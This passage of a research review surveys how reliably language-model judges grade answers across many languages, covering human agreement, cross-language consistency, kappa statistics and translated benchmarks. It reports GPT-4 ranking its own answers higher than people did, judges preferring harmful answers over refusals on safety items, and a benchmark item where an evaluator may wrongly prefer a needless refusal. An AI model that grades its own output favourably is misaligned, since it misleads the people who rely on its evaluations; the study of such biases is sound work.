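| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 was almost as good as another human rater at comparing answers. The figures make it look slightly better than it was, because Watts and colleagues compared it with the combined verdict of three people, which is less noisy than one person's. A judge as good as a typical rater should therefore have scored above 0.54.

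Scoring single answers was only slightly harder for people than comparing two, but much harder for GPT-4. GPT-4 gave higher marks than people did for both language and task quality, and it missed invented content and grammatical mistakes. This generosity is probably the main reason for the difficulty, because it distorts a single score more than a comparison, where both answers benefit from it.

GPT-4 seems to have judged the cultural answers less well because it lacked the relevant knowledge. Its agreement with people fell from 0.37 on the other answers to 0.24 on the cultural ones. People agreed with one another about as well on both (0.49 and 0.47), so the cultural questions weren't especially a matter of taste. This explanation fits the results of *NaijaFacts*, where models lacked most of the Nigerian facts in any language.

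GPT-4 also called fewer ties than people did. When people had marked both answers in a pair as containing invented content, they still chose a winner 53% of the time, while GPT-4 chose one 87% of the time. One bad answer can be better than another, so choosing a winner isn't necessarily wrong. But when Watts and colleagues read some of these cases, they found that GPT-4 had picked winners between two pieces of gibberish and had been misled by confidently worded invented claims.

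### Moderate agreement on answers, close agreement on rankings

GPT-4's rankings of the models had an average Kendall's τ of 0.76 with the human rankings, despite the kappa of 0.49 on the same comparisons. In a typical language, 14 models answered the questions and each took part in about 286 comparisons, enough for many of GPT-4's errors to cancel out in the ranking.

The models were also easy to tell apart, with GPT-4o at or near the top in most languages and Llama 2 7B near the bottom in all of them. With 14 models, a τ of 0.76 means GPT-4 and the raters put about 80 of the 91 pairs of models in the same order.

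Marathi is the clearest example of a language where GPT-4 ranks models much as people do, even though it agrees with them less on individual comparisons. Its agreement on those comparisons was lowest in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, but its rankings of the models in Marathi had a τ of 0.82, higher than in Hindi.

GPT-4 ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher on average than people did, the largest rise among 11 models that Watts and colleagues checked. They conclude that GPT-4 favours its own output. Google's Gemini Pro, which they tested in Hindi and Bengali, also did better when GPT-4 judged than when people did, so GPT-4 may partly have been favouring a style that large commercial models share.

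Rankings based on single scores were less reliable, with an average τ of 0.65. Bengali had the lowest τ, 0.43, which means GPT-4 put about 30 of the 105 pairs of models in the opposite order from people. Odia, Punjabi and Kannada were between 0.53 and 0.55. Agreement on the individual scores was also especially low in Bengali and Odia. In Telugu, scores gave more reliable rankings than comparisons did, with a τ of 0.91 compared with 0.70.

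Scarce training data doesn't explain this pattern well. Bengali has far more text online than Gujarati, but Gujarati had the highest τ for comparisons, 0.85, and Bengali the lowest, 0.66. Each language had its own raters and its own set of only 20 questions, so part of the variation is probably due to chance or differences between raters. The averages across all ten languages are much more reliable than the result for any one of them.

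### Thirteen newer judges in the 2025 shared task

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs shared tasks in which research teams try their systems on a common test. One of the 2025 tasks covered 30 languages and included a test of judges. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that no team submitted a valid entry. The organisers tested 20 well-known models themselves and used up to 13 of them as judges.

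People rated three kinds of output, in fewer languages than the task as a whole covered:

- **Open-ended answers:** 16 models' answers to 46 questions in each of ten languages, for instance a request for a news article about a new shopping centre
- **Summaries:** 17 models' summaries of product and restaurant reviews, with 18 summaries per model in each of 12 languages
- **Translations:** 16 of the 31 language pairs, such as English to Icelandic

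For answers and summaries, human raters and model judges gave scores from 1 to 7 on several criteria, including how natural the text sounded. The judges saw the same instructions as the raters, scored one criterion per call, and returned only a number, without reasoning first.

For open-ended answers in the 2025 shared task, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 ordered 95% of the pairs of models as people did. GPT-4's τ of 0.76 in *PARIKSHA* corresponds to 88%. The increase may not reflect better judges, because the 2025 figure combines ten languages, which evens out errors that differ between languages. Judges with more than 100 billion parameters reached between 83% and 95%. Smaller ones reached only 55% to 73%, where chance would give 50%, so teams that pick a small judge to save money risk unreliable rankings.

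The judges differed much less on single answers, because none of them did well. Kocmi and colleagues took every pair of answers to the same question and counted a judge as right if it preferred the same answer as people did, or if both considered the answers equally good. The best judges were right 57% of the time. Most judges did worst on naturalness, where none exceeded 55%. The models also differed most in naturalness, so it is the quality a native speaker would be most likely to notice.

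Summaries were harder still. The best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with people on 51% of pairs of individual summaries, although it ordered 91% of the pairs of models correctly. For four to nine of the 17 models, depending on the criterion or language, it gave almost every summary a perfect score, whereas people gave even the best model an average of about 6 out of 7. Kocmi and colleagues suspect the good rankings may come from irrelevant properties of the text, and question whether judges are valid for this task at all.

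### Agreement by language

Only the translation results show how each judge did in each language. The table reports soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how much confidence the judge's scores and the human ratings each give that one model is better than another. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. All the translations are from English.

| Translated into | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Command A | DeepSeek V3 | Mistral 7B |
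|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Serbian | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Estonian | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Chinese | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Bhojpuri | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Maasai | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

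Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, has by far the least text of the eight languages, and three of the four large judges in the table did worst on it. The fourth, DeepSeek V3, did worst on Egyptian Arabic. Otherwise, how well the judges did in a language had little to do with how much text it has. For example, GPT-4.1 did better in Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million speakers, than in Japanese.

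Much of that difference comes from how far apart the translations were in quality. People gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 average scores of 78, 68 and 48 out of 100 in Icelandic, and 86, 84 and 79 in Japanese, so the Icelandic translations were easier to rank. A low figure in this table can mean either that the judge knows the language badly or that the translation models were closely matched.

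Both probably apply to Maasai. People gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's Maasai translations an average of 10 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4's an average of 8, so the judges had to rank translations that were nearly all bad.

The better results for single translations into Maasai are misleading. Ten of the 12 judges have the same accuracy, 0.49. The scoring method counts small gaps between a judge's scores as ties, and uses whichever cut-off gives that judge the highest accuracy. For these ten, the best cut-off almost certainly made every pair a tie, which was correct whenever people had also given both translations the same score. Command A scored higher in Maasai (0.49) than in Czech (0.38), although it apparently distinguished the Maasai translations no better than a judge that never read them.

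When the task called for Egyptian Arabic, most models answered in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, and people marked them down. As a judge, Mistral 7B scored 0.21, well below chance, so it tended to prefer the models that people liked least. It had probably learned to rate standard Arabic highly. GPT-4.1 mostly avoided this mistake. Judges can grade one variety of a language badly even when the language as a whole has plenty of text.

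Kocmi and colleagues had no human ratings of translations into Bengali, Greek, Hindi, Indonesian, Kannada, Lithuanian, Marathi, Persian, Romanian, Swedish, Thai, Turkish or Vietnamese. They ranked the models in these languages with three translation metrics and two judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. GPT-4.1's judgments therefore helped rank its own translations in languages where nobody had checked those judgments. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they left out the judges because nobody had established that judges were reliable there, and instead counted the character sequences each translation shared with a human one.

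Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, compared judges across seven languages and found that most judges' scores correlated better with human ratings in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. Together with the Maasai and Bhojpuri results, this makes it likely that judges really do perform worse in low-resource languages. But the exceptions are large enough that a team can't use the amount of text available in a language to predict how well a judge will do in it.

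### Newer judges and the 2026 shared task

Hada and colleagues and Watts and colleagues both used GPT-4-32K, which OpenAI has since retired. Some of their findings have held up on newer models. Judges in the 2025 shared task again ranked models far better than they graded single answers, and so did the 2026 judges tested by Han and Kim. GPT-4.1 was also a generous judge, as its run of perfect scores shows. Zhou and colleagues used parallel text to test a separate question, whether judges are more generous in lower-resource languages.

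Other findings still rest on tests of GPT-4-32K, including its insensitivity to shuffled words in Chinese and Japanese, its poor performance on cultural questions, and its poor scoring in Bengali and Odia. The 2025 shared task didn't report on any of these separately. The best current models answer knowledge questions almost as well in Bengali as in English, so they may well judge Bengali better than GPT-4 did. But that isn't a safe assumption, because the 2025 results show that a strong model's judgements of single answers can still differ greatly from people's. Hada and colleagues advised in 2023 that a judge be checked in each language before anyone relies on it, and Mehrabi and colleagues gave much the same advice in 2026 after testing four open-weight judges.

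The 2026 edition of the shared task came closer to covering the languages where such checks are most needed. According to WMT's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026), the test covered 24 languages, including Yoruba, Bhojpuri, Haitian Creole and Central Kurdish. But the task now focused on small models that follow instructions, and the organisers dropped the separate test of judges. They planned to use both automatic and human evaluation.

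Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST*, describe one entry, an 8-billion-parameter model they adapted mainly for ten languages. For the official score on open-ended answers, three judges voted on whether each answer met a set of rules. The model averaged 73.6 in its ten target languages and 62.4 across all 24, which implies about 54 in the other 14. Those 14, which include Yoruba but also Chinese and Japanese, had far fewer training examples, so the model's answers in them were probably worse. The judges may also have been worse in some of these languages, and the scores don't distinguish these two effects.

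Sant and colleagues also scored their model's answers with their own judge, Gemma 4. It ranked the ten target languages in almost the same order as the official judges did (Spearman's ρ = 0.95), with Finnish and Slovak at the bottom and English, Spanish and Portuguese at the top. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because judges trained on similar data can miss the same errors. Comparing the three official judges' votes with Yoruba speakers' ratings of the same answers would be more useful to the Yoruba team.

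## Whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages

Watts and colleagues needed about 91,000 human ratings to test GPT-4 in ten Indian languages, and nobody could collect that many for most low-resource languages. A consistency test, which compares a judge's verdicts on the same content in different languages, needs no human raters. If the judge accepts an answer in English and rejects the same answer in Yoruba, it is wrong in one of the two languages.

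This reasoning assumes that the two versions are equally good, but a clumsy Yoruba translation may deserve its lower grade. The reasoning also assumes that the judge is otherwise consistent. A judge that changes some verdicts when the answers are reordered would probably change some between languages even if it handled both languages equally well.

### Five judges in 25 languages

Fu and Liu ran a large test of this kind in 2025, and later studies often cite its main figure. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, a model built specially for multilingual use. The texts came from five existing datasets: questions about short passages, school mathematics problems, translations, summaries and dialogues. Together they cover 25 languages, but Swahili, Bengali and Telugu appear only in the mathematics problems.

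The judges graded each dataset's own reference answers, which were supposed to be correct, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them or given each a 5 out of 5. Fu and Liu used only correct answers because wrong answers that match across many languages are hard to find.

The 50 Fleiss' kappas between languages in their main results have a mean of 0.21, lower than the average of about 0.3 that they report. The mean is 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Only GPT-4o's kappas average close to 0.3.

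Fu and Liu also compared each language with English separately. On the passage questions, the kappas for Spanish and German were between 0.30 and 0.61. On the mathematics problems, the kappa between Llama's verdicts in Telugu and in English was 0.002. Fu and Liu conclude that judges are less consistent in low-resource languages, but they count Arabic as low-resource, while Joshi and colleagues put it in their highest-resource class.

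Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had a higher kappa on translations than the 72-billion-parameter version. Aya's multilingual training didn't seem to help either. Asking GPT-4o to justify its grade raised its kappa on the passage questions from 0.25 to 0.32, but also adding a more detailed rubric lowered it to 0.22.

For teams that can't use GPT-4o, Fu and Liu suggest a majority vote of Llama, Qwen and Aya. The vote was more consistent than the worst of the three in eight of ten tests, but it was also less consistent than the best of the three in eight of ten, so a team that can identify the best judge should use it alone.

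### What a kappa of 0.3 means here

Kappa is a poor measure for this test because nearly all the verdicts should be the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the reference answers to the passage questions and had a kappa of only 0.14. With so many acceptances, chance agreement was already very high:

$$0.9767^2 + 0.0233^2 = 0.954$$

Rearranging the formula for Fleiss' kappa gives the raw agreement, which is how often the verdicts in two languages match:

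$$\bar{P} = 0.954 + 0.14 \times (1 - 0.954) \approx 0.96$$

So GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in two languages about 96% of the time. The highest kappa in the study was 0.54, for GPT-4o on summaries. GPT-4o accepted 65.57% of the summaries, which makes chance agreement 54.8% and raw agreement about 79%. Its kappa on summaries was nearly four times GPT-3.5's on passage questions, but its verdicts changed between languages about five times as often.

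The table applies the same calculation to some of the other yes-or-no results.

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Raw agreement between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, passage questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Aya Expanse, passage questions | 96.9% | 0.30 | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5, translations | 92.4% | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
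| Llama 3.3, passage questions | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| Llama 3.3, translations | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Measuring agreement among several raters* calls it the kappa paradox and notes that it affects every measure of the kappa type. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases, and a measure called AC1 is then a better choice. AC1 takes chance agreement to be $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers accepted. AC1 is 0.96 for GPT-3.5 on the passage questions and 0.62 for GPT-4o on the summaries, which reverses their order.

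The problem is worse when every answer is correct. A perfect judge would accept them all, so chance agreement would be 1 and kappa would be undefined, because its formula would divide zero by zero. To get a kappa near 1, a judge has to reject some correct answers, and the same ones in every language. GPT-4o came closest to this on the summaries, and its rejections may have been justified, since some reference summaries are probably poor.

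Mehrabi and colleagues had the same problem in October 2026. They also had judges score mostly reference answers. They warn that Fleiss' kappa fell towards zero on these scores despite substantial raw agreement, and they call this an artefact of the skewed scores. But in their introduction they still cite the 0.3 from Fu and Liu as evidence that judges are inconsistent.

Part of the claim holds. Llama 3.3 was inconsistent by any measure. Its verdicts on the passage questions matched in 69% of cases, barely above the 67% expected by chance, and its verdicts on translations matched in only 58%. Most of the judges were also inconsistent on mathematics, where raw agreement was 59% for Llama, 60% for Aya, 69% for GPT-3.5, 73% for Qwen and 80% for GPT-4o. Llama's near-zero kappa between Telugu and English probably reflects real inconsistency, because Llama accepted only 64% of the mathematics answers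 overall, so its verdicts weren't heavily skewed towards acceptance.

The conclusion about multilingual training is much weaker. Aya had the highest raw agreement of the five judges, 84% averaged over the five tasks, despite doing badly on mathematics. This doesn't prove that the training helped, because Aya also accepted a lot of answers, and a judge that accepts every answer is perfectly consistent. A test has to include some wrong answers to distinguish consistency from leniency.

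### Tests with right and wrong answers

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice exams to get wrong answers that match across languages. Professional translators had put the 11,478 questions into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. For each question, seven judges chose the better answer between the correct option and one wrong option. Guessing would be right half the time in every language, so accuracy can be compared directly between languages.

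The judges did best in European languages, less well in Asian ones, and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 and a small Qwen model were close to guessing. The amount of web text in each language explains only part of this order, since the judges did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, which have more text online. Zhou, Luo and colleagues suggest that similarity to English also matters. The gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects like psychology and economics.

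This test measures knowledge as much as judgement, because a judge can't pick the correct option if it can't answer the question in Yoruba. Most of the judges also had to reply with a single digit, without reasoning first. Stronger models now answer exam questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English, so they would probably do much better on this test, but a cheap open model might not.

The researchers also paired an English answer with one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, Aya almost always favoured the English answer, while some of the other judges preferred the answer in the language of the question.

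Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, got a different result with newer judges. The test used 419 pairs of responses in which one response clearly follows its instructions better than the other. GPT-4.1 Mini translated each pair into Chinese and was told to preserve every mistake. Four inexpensive commercial models then judged each pair in both languages, with the two responses shown in both orders.

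| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% |

Counting changed verdicts avoids the trouble with kappa, but the counts need a baseline. When Yin swapped only the order of the two responses in the English pairs, Haiku changed its verdict on 13.6% of them and DeepSeek on 9.3%. Switching to Chinese changed only slightly more verdicts than swapping the order, so a large part of the inconsistency may have nothing to do with language.

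The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a language problem, because random changes in verdicts would help about as often as they hurt when a judge is near 50% accuracy. Otherwise, they would hurt only in proportion to how often they happen. Swapping the order can't explain the drop either, since the averages include both orders. GPT-4.1 Mini went from right to wrong on about 10% of its verdicts and from wrong to right on about 4%.

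Some of the loss may come from the translations. If GPT-4.1 Mini accidentally repaired a mistake in the worse response while translating it, the pair became harder to judge. Yin's automatic check flagged 19 suspicious items, and leaving them out barely changed the results. But the check looked only for things like missing numbers and shortened text, so it would have missed a subtle repair.

Yin also showed the judges a good English response next to its own Chinese translation. They declared a tie in 82% to 98% of cases and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. This doesn't necessarily contradict the preference for English in *Fairness or Fluency?*, where the judges couldn't declare a tie and one answer was always wrong. A judge that is uncertain about the facts and has to choose may favour the language it handles best.

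Chinese has a lot of training text, so these figures are probably close to the best case for a judge of this kind. The Yoruba team should expect its judge to lose more accuracy, although neither study shows how much a leading model would lose in late 2026.

### Dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Parallel text is scarce for long chatbot conversations, so Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, tried to do without it. They had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, using the same instructions and the same mix of industries and customer problems. GPT-5 mini then graded 100 dialogues per model in each language, and they checked whether it ranked the models in the same order in all three languages.

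The judge's assessments of grammar, readability and fluency mostly agreed across languages, with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.70 between any two of the languages. For coherence, or whether a conversation makes sense as a whole, the researchers report a τ of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that a judge's assessment of coherence doesn't carry over even between related languages.

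The design can't fully support that conclusion. Each model wrote new dialogues in each language, so only the instructions were the same. If a model writes more coherent Finnish than Hungarian, the judge would be right to rank it differently in the two languages. Chung and Freienthal argue that the dialogues were of similar quality because they scored similarly on automatic measures of content, but they accept that these measures could miss differences in coherence.

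A bigger problem with the coherence result is that the τ of −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian in the main text conflicts with the paper's own average scores. Those averages put the six models in almost the same order in all three languages, with GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 at the top, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral in the middle, and Command R and Llama 3.1 8B at the bottom. τ calculated from them is 0.8 or more for every pair of languages. The paper's appendix also describes the coherence rankings as stable between Finnish and Hungarian.

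Some changes in the ranking would be unsurprising, because the top two models never differ by more than 0.02 points. But a near-zero correlation doesn't fit the published averages, so the claim that judges fail on coherence needs another test. The result for grammar and fluency is more believable, and it fits the shared task's finding that large judges usually rank whole models well.

Three native speakers also graded 100 of the Estonian dialogues. They found about 84% coherent but often criticized the wording as too formal or as English phrases translated word for word. A stable ranking wouldn't reveal a problem like this if every model had it.

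### The language and style of the instructions

The language of the judge's instructions hardly mattered for GPT-5 mini, at least in Estonian. When Chung and Freienthal repeated their Estonian test with a native speaker's translation of the instructions, the scores changed by less than 0.05.

The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal for the open-weight judges that Mehrabi and colleagues tested. They compared nine ways of prompting a judge, such as adding sample grades, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or telling the judge to act as a professional translator. Four judges used these prompts on 13 datasets in 27 languages, 18 of which the researchers class as low-resource, and produced about 1.07 million scores. Translating the instructions raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32.

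The changes behind these averages differ greatly between languages. Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points in Yoruba, 1.56 in Hausa and 1.20 in Swahili, but barely moved in Igbo, Zulu or Kinyarwanda and rose slightly in French and Spanish. Gemma's scores rose most in Spanish, by 1.84 points. The amount of training text doesn't predict either model's pattern.

Part of the effect may come from the prompts. The translated version was shorter than the English one, and native speakers checked the translations for only some languages, including French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian. Bad Yoruba instructions could therefore have caused some of Aya's drop, but not all of it, because the two Qwen judges received the same instructions and their scores changed by no more than 0.03. Gemma's scores also rose partly because they were unusually low with the basic English prompt, averaging 2.29 out of 5 on question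 answering even though most of the answers were correct.

Overall, the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of prompting strategy explained 1.2%. The combination of the two explained a further 5.6%, so a strategy's effect depended heavily on which judge used it. A prompt tuned for Gemma may make Aya a worse judge.

Mehrabi and colleagues also checked whether the judges agreed on which strategies gave higher scores. For translations, the average rank correlation between judges was 0.46 in high-resource languages and 0.04 in low-resource ones, which they interpret as judges becoming less stable as resources fall. But the correlation didn't fall steadily across the groups in between. It was 0.02 for Catalan, Persian and Arabic, then 0.39 for Hausa and Swahili. For summaries, the high-resource group had the lowest correlation, at −0.30. With so few strategies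 to rank, these correlations are noisy and don't establish a trend.

Another of their results shows why the content has to stay fixed. In the translation task, language explained 32.5% of the variation in scores, but this overstates the inconsistency because one of the three datasets contained machine translations that really were better in some languages than in others. When the researchers removed that dataset, language explained only 3.0%.

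On summaries alone, step-by-step reasoning was only slightly more consistent across languages than adding sample grades. It seemed to be the most consistent strategy overall, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers didn't use it for translation, where scores varied most.

Consistency is also weak evidence that the scores are right, so Mehrabi and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of translations involving 11 African languages. Translated instructions produced both the highest correlation for single translations, 0.46 for Gemma, and the lowest, 0.22 for Aya. With one of the English prompts, the correlations were 0.41 for Gemma and 0.33 for Aya. Changing the instructions therefore affected how well the judges told good translations from bad ones, as well as how generous they were. Nobody has made this comparison for summaries or question answering in the same languages.

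Asking the judge to translate the text into English internally before grading it gave the lowest average correlation with human ratings of any strategy. Translating the text in a separate step may work better. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) translated models' responses into English before a judge scored them, then compared the scores with those for the original text. The scores were similar for languages with plenty of training text and slightly different for Zulu. But the paper compared only the overall spread of scores, which could stay the same even if many individual verdicts changed.

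### Consistent mistakes

A consistency test can expose a bad judge, but a judge can pass it and still often be wrong. Suppose the Yoruba team has 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, each in English and Yoruba. One judge accepts all the correct answers and the same 60 wrong ones in both languages. Its kappa between the languages is 1 because its verdicts never change, but it is right only 70% of the time. A second judge is right 95% of the time in English and 85% in Yoruba. Its verdicts match in at most 90% of cases, so someone choosing on consistency alone would pick the first judge.

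Mistakes like the first judge's are likely when a judge lacks the relevant knowledge. For example, a judge that doesn't know the Nigerian statistics in *NaijaFacts* could accept the same false figure in both English and Yoruba. Including answers known to be wrong, as Yin and Zhou, Luo and colleagues did, solves this problem for factual errors and ignored instructions.

Comparing verdicts across languages doesn't work for errors that exist in only one language. If a chatbot writes ọkọ (husband) where it needs ọkọ̀ (vehicle), no English sentence contains the same mistake, so there is nothing to compare the Yoruba verdict with. The same is true of an answer that is grammatical but not something a Yoruba speaker would write. To find out whether a judge catches these problems, the team needs someone who reads Yoruba.

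## Benchmarks of better and worse answers, translated and native

A preference benchmark lets teams reuse existing judgements. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the evaluator has to pick the better one. The share of items it gets right is its pairwise accuracy, and random guessing would give 50%.

One Indonesian item asks for the best way to destroy an opponent in chess. The better response gives tips on playing well, and the worse one refuses, saying that hurting people is unethical. An evaluator that recognises "destroy" but doesn't follow the rest of the sentence may pick the refusal.

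Pairwise accuracy can't reveal inflated scores, because adding two points to every Yoruba response's score wouldn't change which response wins each pair. Zhou and colleagues studied score inflation separately.

### An English benchmark in 22 other languages

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) is a translation of the English benchmark RewardBench into 22 languages. Chinese appears in two scripts, so there are 23 versions of the same 2,869 items. Half of the items are reasoning problems, mainly code and mathematics. The rest cover ordinary chat, harder chat and safety.

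Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate for the translations, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as professional human work. People checked the machine output and removed prompts that had several translation errors or depended on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon".

Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish also picked the better response in a sample of items. They agreed with the English labels 80% to 87% of the time before the clean-up and 94% to 98% afterwards. Most disagreements were on safety items where an annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers discussed these with the annotators before settling the labels, so the later figures are not fully independent. They report no native-speaker check for the other 19 languages.

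The table shows accuracy for five of the 23 evaluators. The first two are prompted judges and the others are reward models.

| Evaluator | Portuguese | Indonesian | Hindi | Hebrew | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.9% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.8% | 76.6% | 76.8% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 78.3% | 72.9% | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 75.5% | 72.2% | 60.9% | 70.3% | 64.4% |
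| Tülu 2.5 13B | 75.2% | 66.8% | 56.3% | 57.2% | 57.7% |

Prompted judges lost about 3 points on average compared with English, and reward models lost more than 8. A likely cause of the difference is that the reward models learned their preferences mostly from English examples. Size doesn't explain it, because Gemma 2 is about as small as the reward models and was almost as steady as GPT-4 Turbo.

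Averaged over all 23 evaluators, accuracy ranged from 64% in Persian to 70% in Portuguese. Persian, Hebrew and Hindi all scored below Arabic in the full results, although the paper's text names Arabic as the worst language. The least-resourced languages in the benchmark, such as Greek, Hebrew and Indonesian, are in class 3 of the scheme by Joshi and colleagues, so the benchmark provides little evidence about a language like Yoruba.

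The loss also depended on the type of item. On ordinary chat, the seven prompted judges among the ten best evaluators lost less than 3 points each, but URM lost 21. On harder chat, all ten lost between 2 and 12 points. Reasoning had the smallest average loss, about 2 points, probably because code and equations change little in translation.

Gureja and colleagues also translated the benchmark with NLLB, an open translation model that they considered weaker than Google Translate. Evaluators scored 1 to 3 points higher on the Google version. GPT-4 Turbo's drops from its English scores averaged less than 2 points over the four categories, so translation flaws could account for all of them.

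One part of the benchmark doesn't reuse labels from English. It consists of pairs of translations between English and either German or Chinese, which human translators had rated. GPT-4o picked the better translation 98% of the time when the pair was in Chinese and the ratings were far apart, but only 61% of the time when the pair was in German and the ratings were close.

### Judges that read images

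Translation quality matters even more in a benchmark for judges that read images as well as text. For *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to translate two English datasets into 24 languages. Including the English originals, the benchmark has more than 60,000 items, each with an image, a question and two answers. They started with the languages in M-RewardBench and added Bengali and Kazakh because they considered none of the M-RewardBench languages low-resource.

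One item shows a dog tied to a bench, and the worse answer describes a nonexistent inscription on the bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked the better answer in English but the worse one in French, where it praised the invented inscription as a detail.

On the first dataset, which covers general questions about images, GPT-5 was the best of the 22 judges, averaging 81.3%, with 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. The best open model, Qwen3-VL 32B, averaged 68.8%, and fell from 69.6% in English to 62.0% in Kazakh. Most judges did worst in Kazakh. Some were poor in every language, including Flash-Lite, which averaged 41% and did no better in English.

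When Laskar and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with two weaker translators, Qwen3-VL 32B's average fell to 64.4% with one and 58.1% with the other. The weakest translator lowered this judge's average more than the move from English to Kazakh did. A low score on a translated benchmark may therefore reflect the quality of the translation more than the ability of the judge.

The order of the answers also affected judges more in other languages than in English. Reversing the order changed the accuracy of the InternVL 3.5 models by an average of 16 points in English and 31 points in other languages.

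The second dataset contains questions about charts. It had no human labels, so GPT-5 labelled the items, and at least two of three human reviewers agreed with its labels on 93.5% of 300 sampled items. Scores on this dataset therefore measure how often a judge agrees with GPT-5. Qwen3-VL 32B agreed 67.4% of the time.

### Items made for each language

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) built *MM-EVAL* to avoid the errors of translating a whole benchmark and to test problems that don't arise in English. Its main benchmark has 4,981 items in 18 languages, but no group of items covers all 18.

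| Items | Languages | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11 | A correct solution by Qwen 2.5 | An incorrect solution by Qwen 2.5 |
| Chat | 7 | The reply people ranked higher | The reply people ranked lower |
| Linguistics | 6 | The right answer about rhymes, homophones or alphabetical order | A wrong answer |
| Language mixing | 7 | A reply in one language | The same reply with foreign words inserted |
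| Safety | 10 | A refusal by GPT-4o mini | A harmful answer translated from English |

Only the benchmark's chat and linguistics items were originally written in their own languages. The mathematics questions come from a translated dataset, GPT-4o translated the language-mixing prompts before native speakers revised them, and Google Translate produced the safety prompts.

The language-mixing items cover a common fault in multilingual chatbots, which sometimes insert words from another language into a reply. GPT-4o chose the reply without mixing only 69% of the time. A trained judge called Self-Taught Evaluator chose it 98% of the time, but did much worse than GPT-4o on linguistics.

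Most evaluators scored near or below 50% on safety. GPT-4 got 43% and GPT-3.5 got 8%, so both tended to prefer the harmful answer. This is surprising because Son and colleagues found the refusals more fluent than the machine-translated harmful answers, so even an evaluator that judged only fluency should have preferred the refusals.

### Low-resource languages in the native benchmark

Son and colleagues count Basque, Galician, Swahili and Telugu as low-resource because each makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. They report that accuracy in these languages was 12.8% lower than in English on linguistics and 18.4% lower on safety.

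The linguistics figure comes from Galician alone, because the other three languages have no linguistics items. Galician is also an easy case, since it is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish. GPT-4 got 97% in English, 92% in Galician and 79% in German, although German has far more training text than Galician. With 75 items per language, the 5-point gap between English and Galician could be chance.

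The safety result is stronger because it covers three of the languages. Skywork, the reward model that did best on safety, fell from 91% in English to about 65% in Basque and Swahili, but only to 87% in Galician.

In mathematics, the pattern reversed: GPT-4o scored 90% in Telugu and 78% in English. Son and colleagues think Qwen's wrong solutions were less convincing in low-resource languages, which made them easier to reject. If so, GPT-4o scored higher in Telugu because the items were easier, not because it judged mathematics better in that language.

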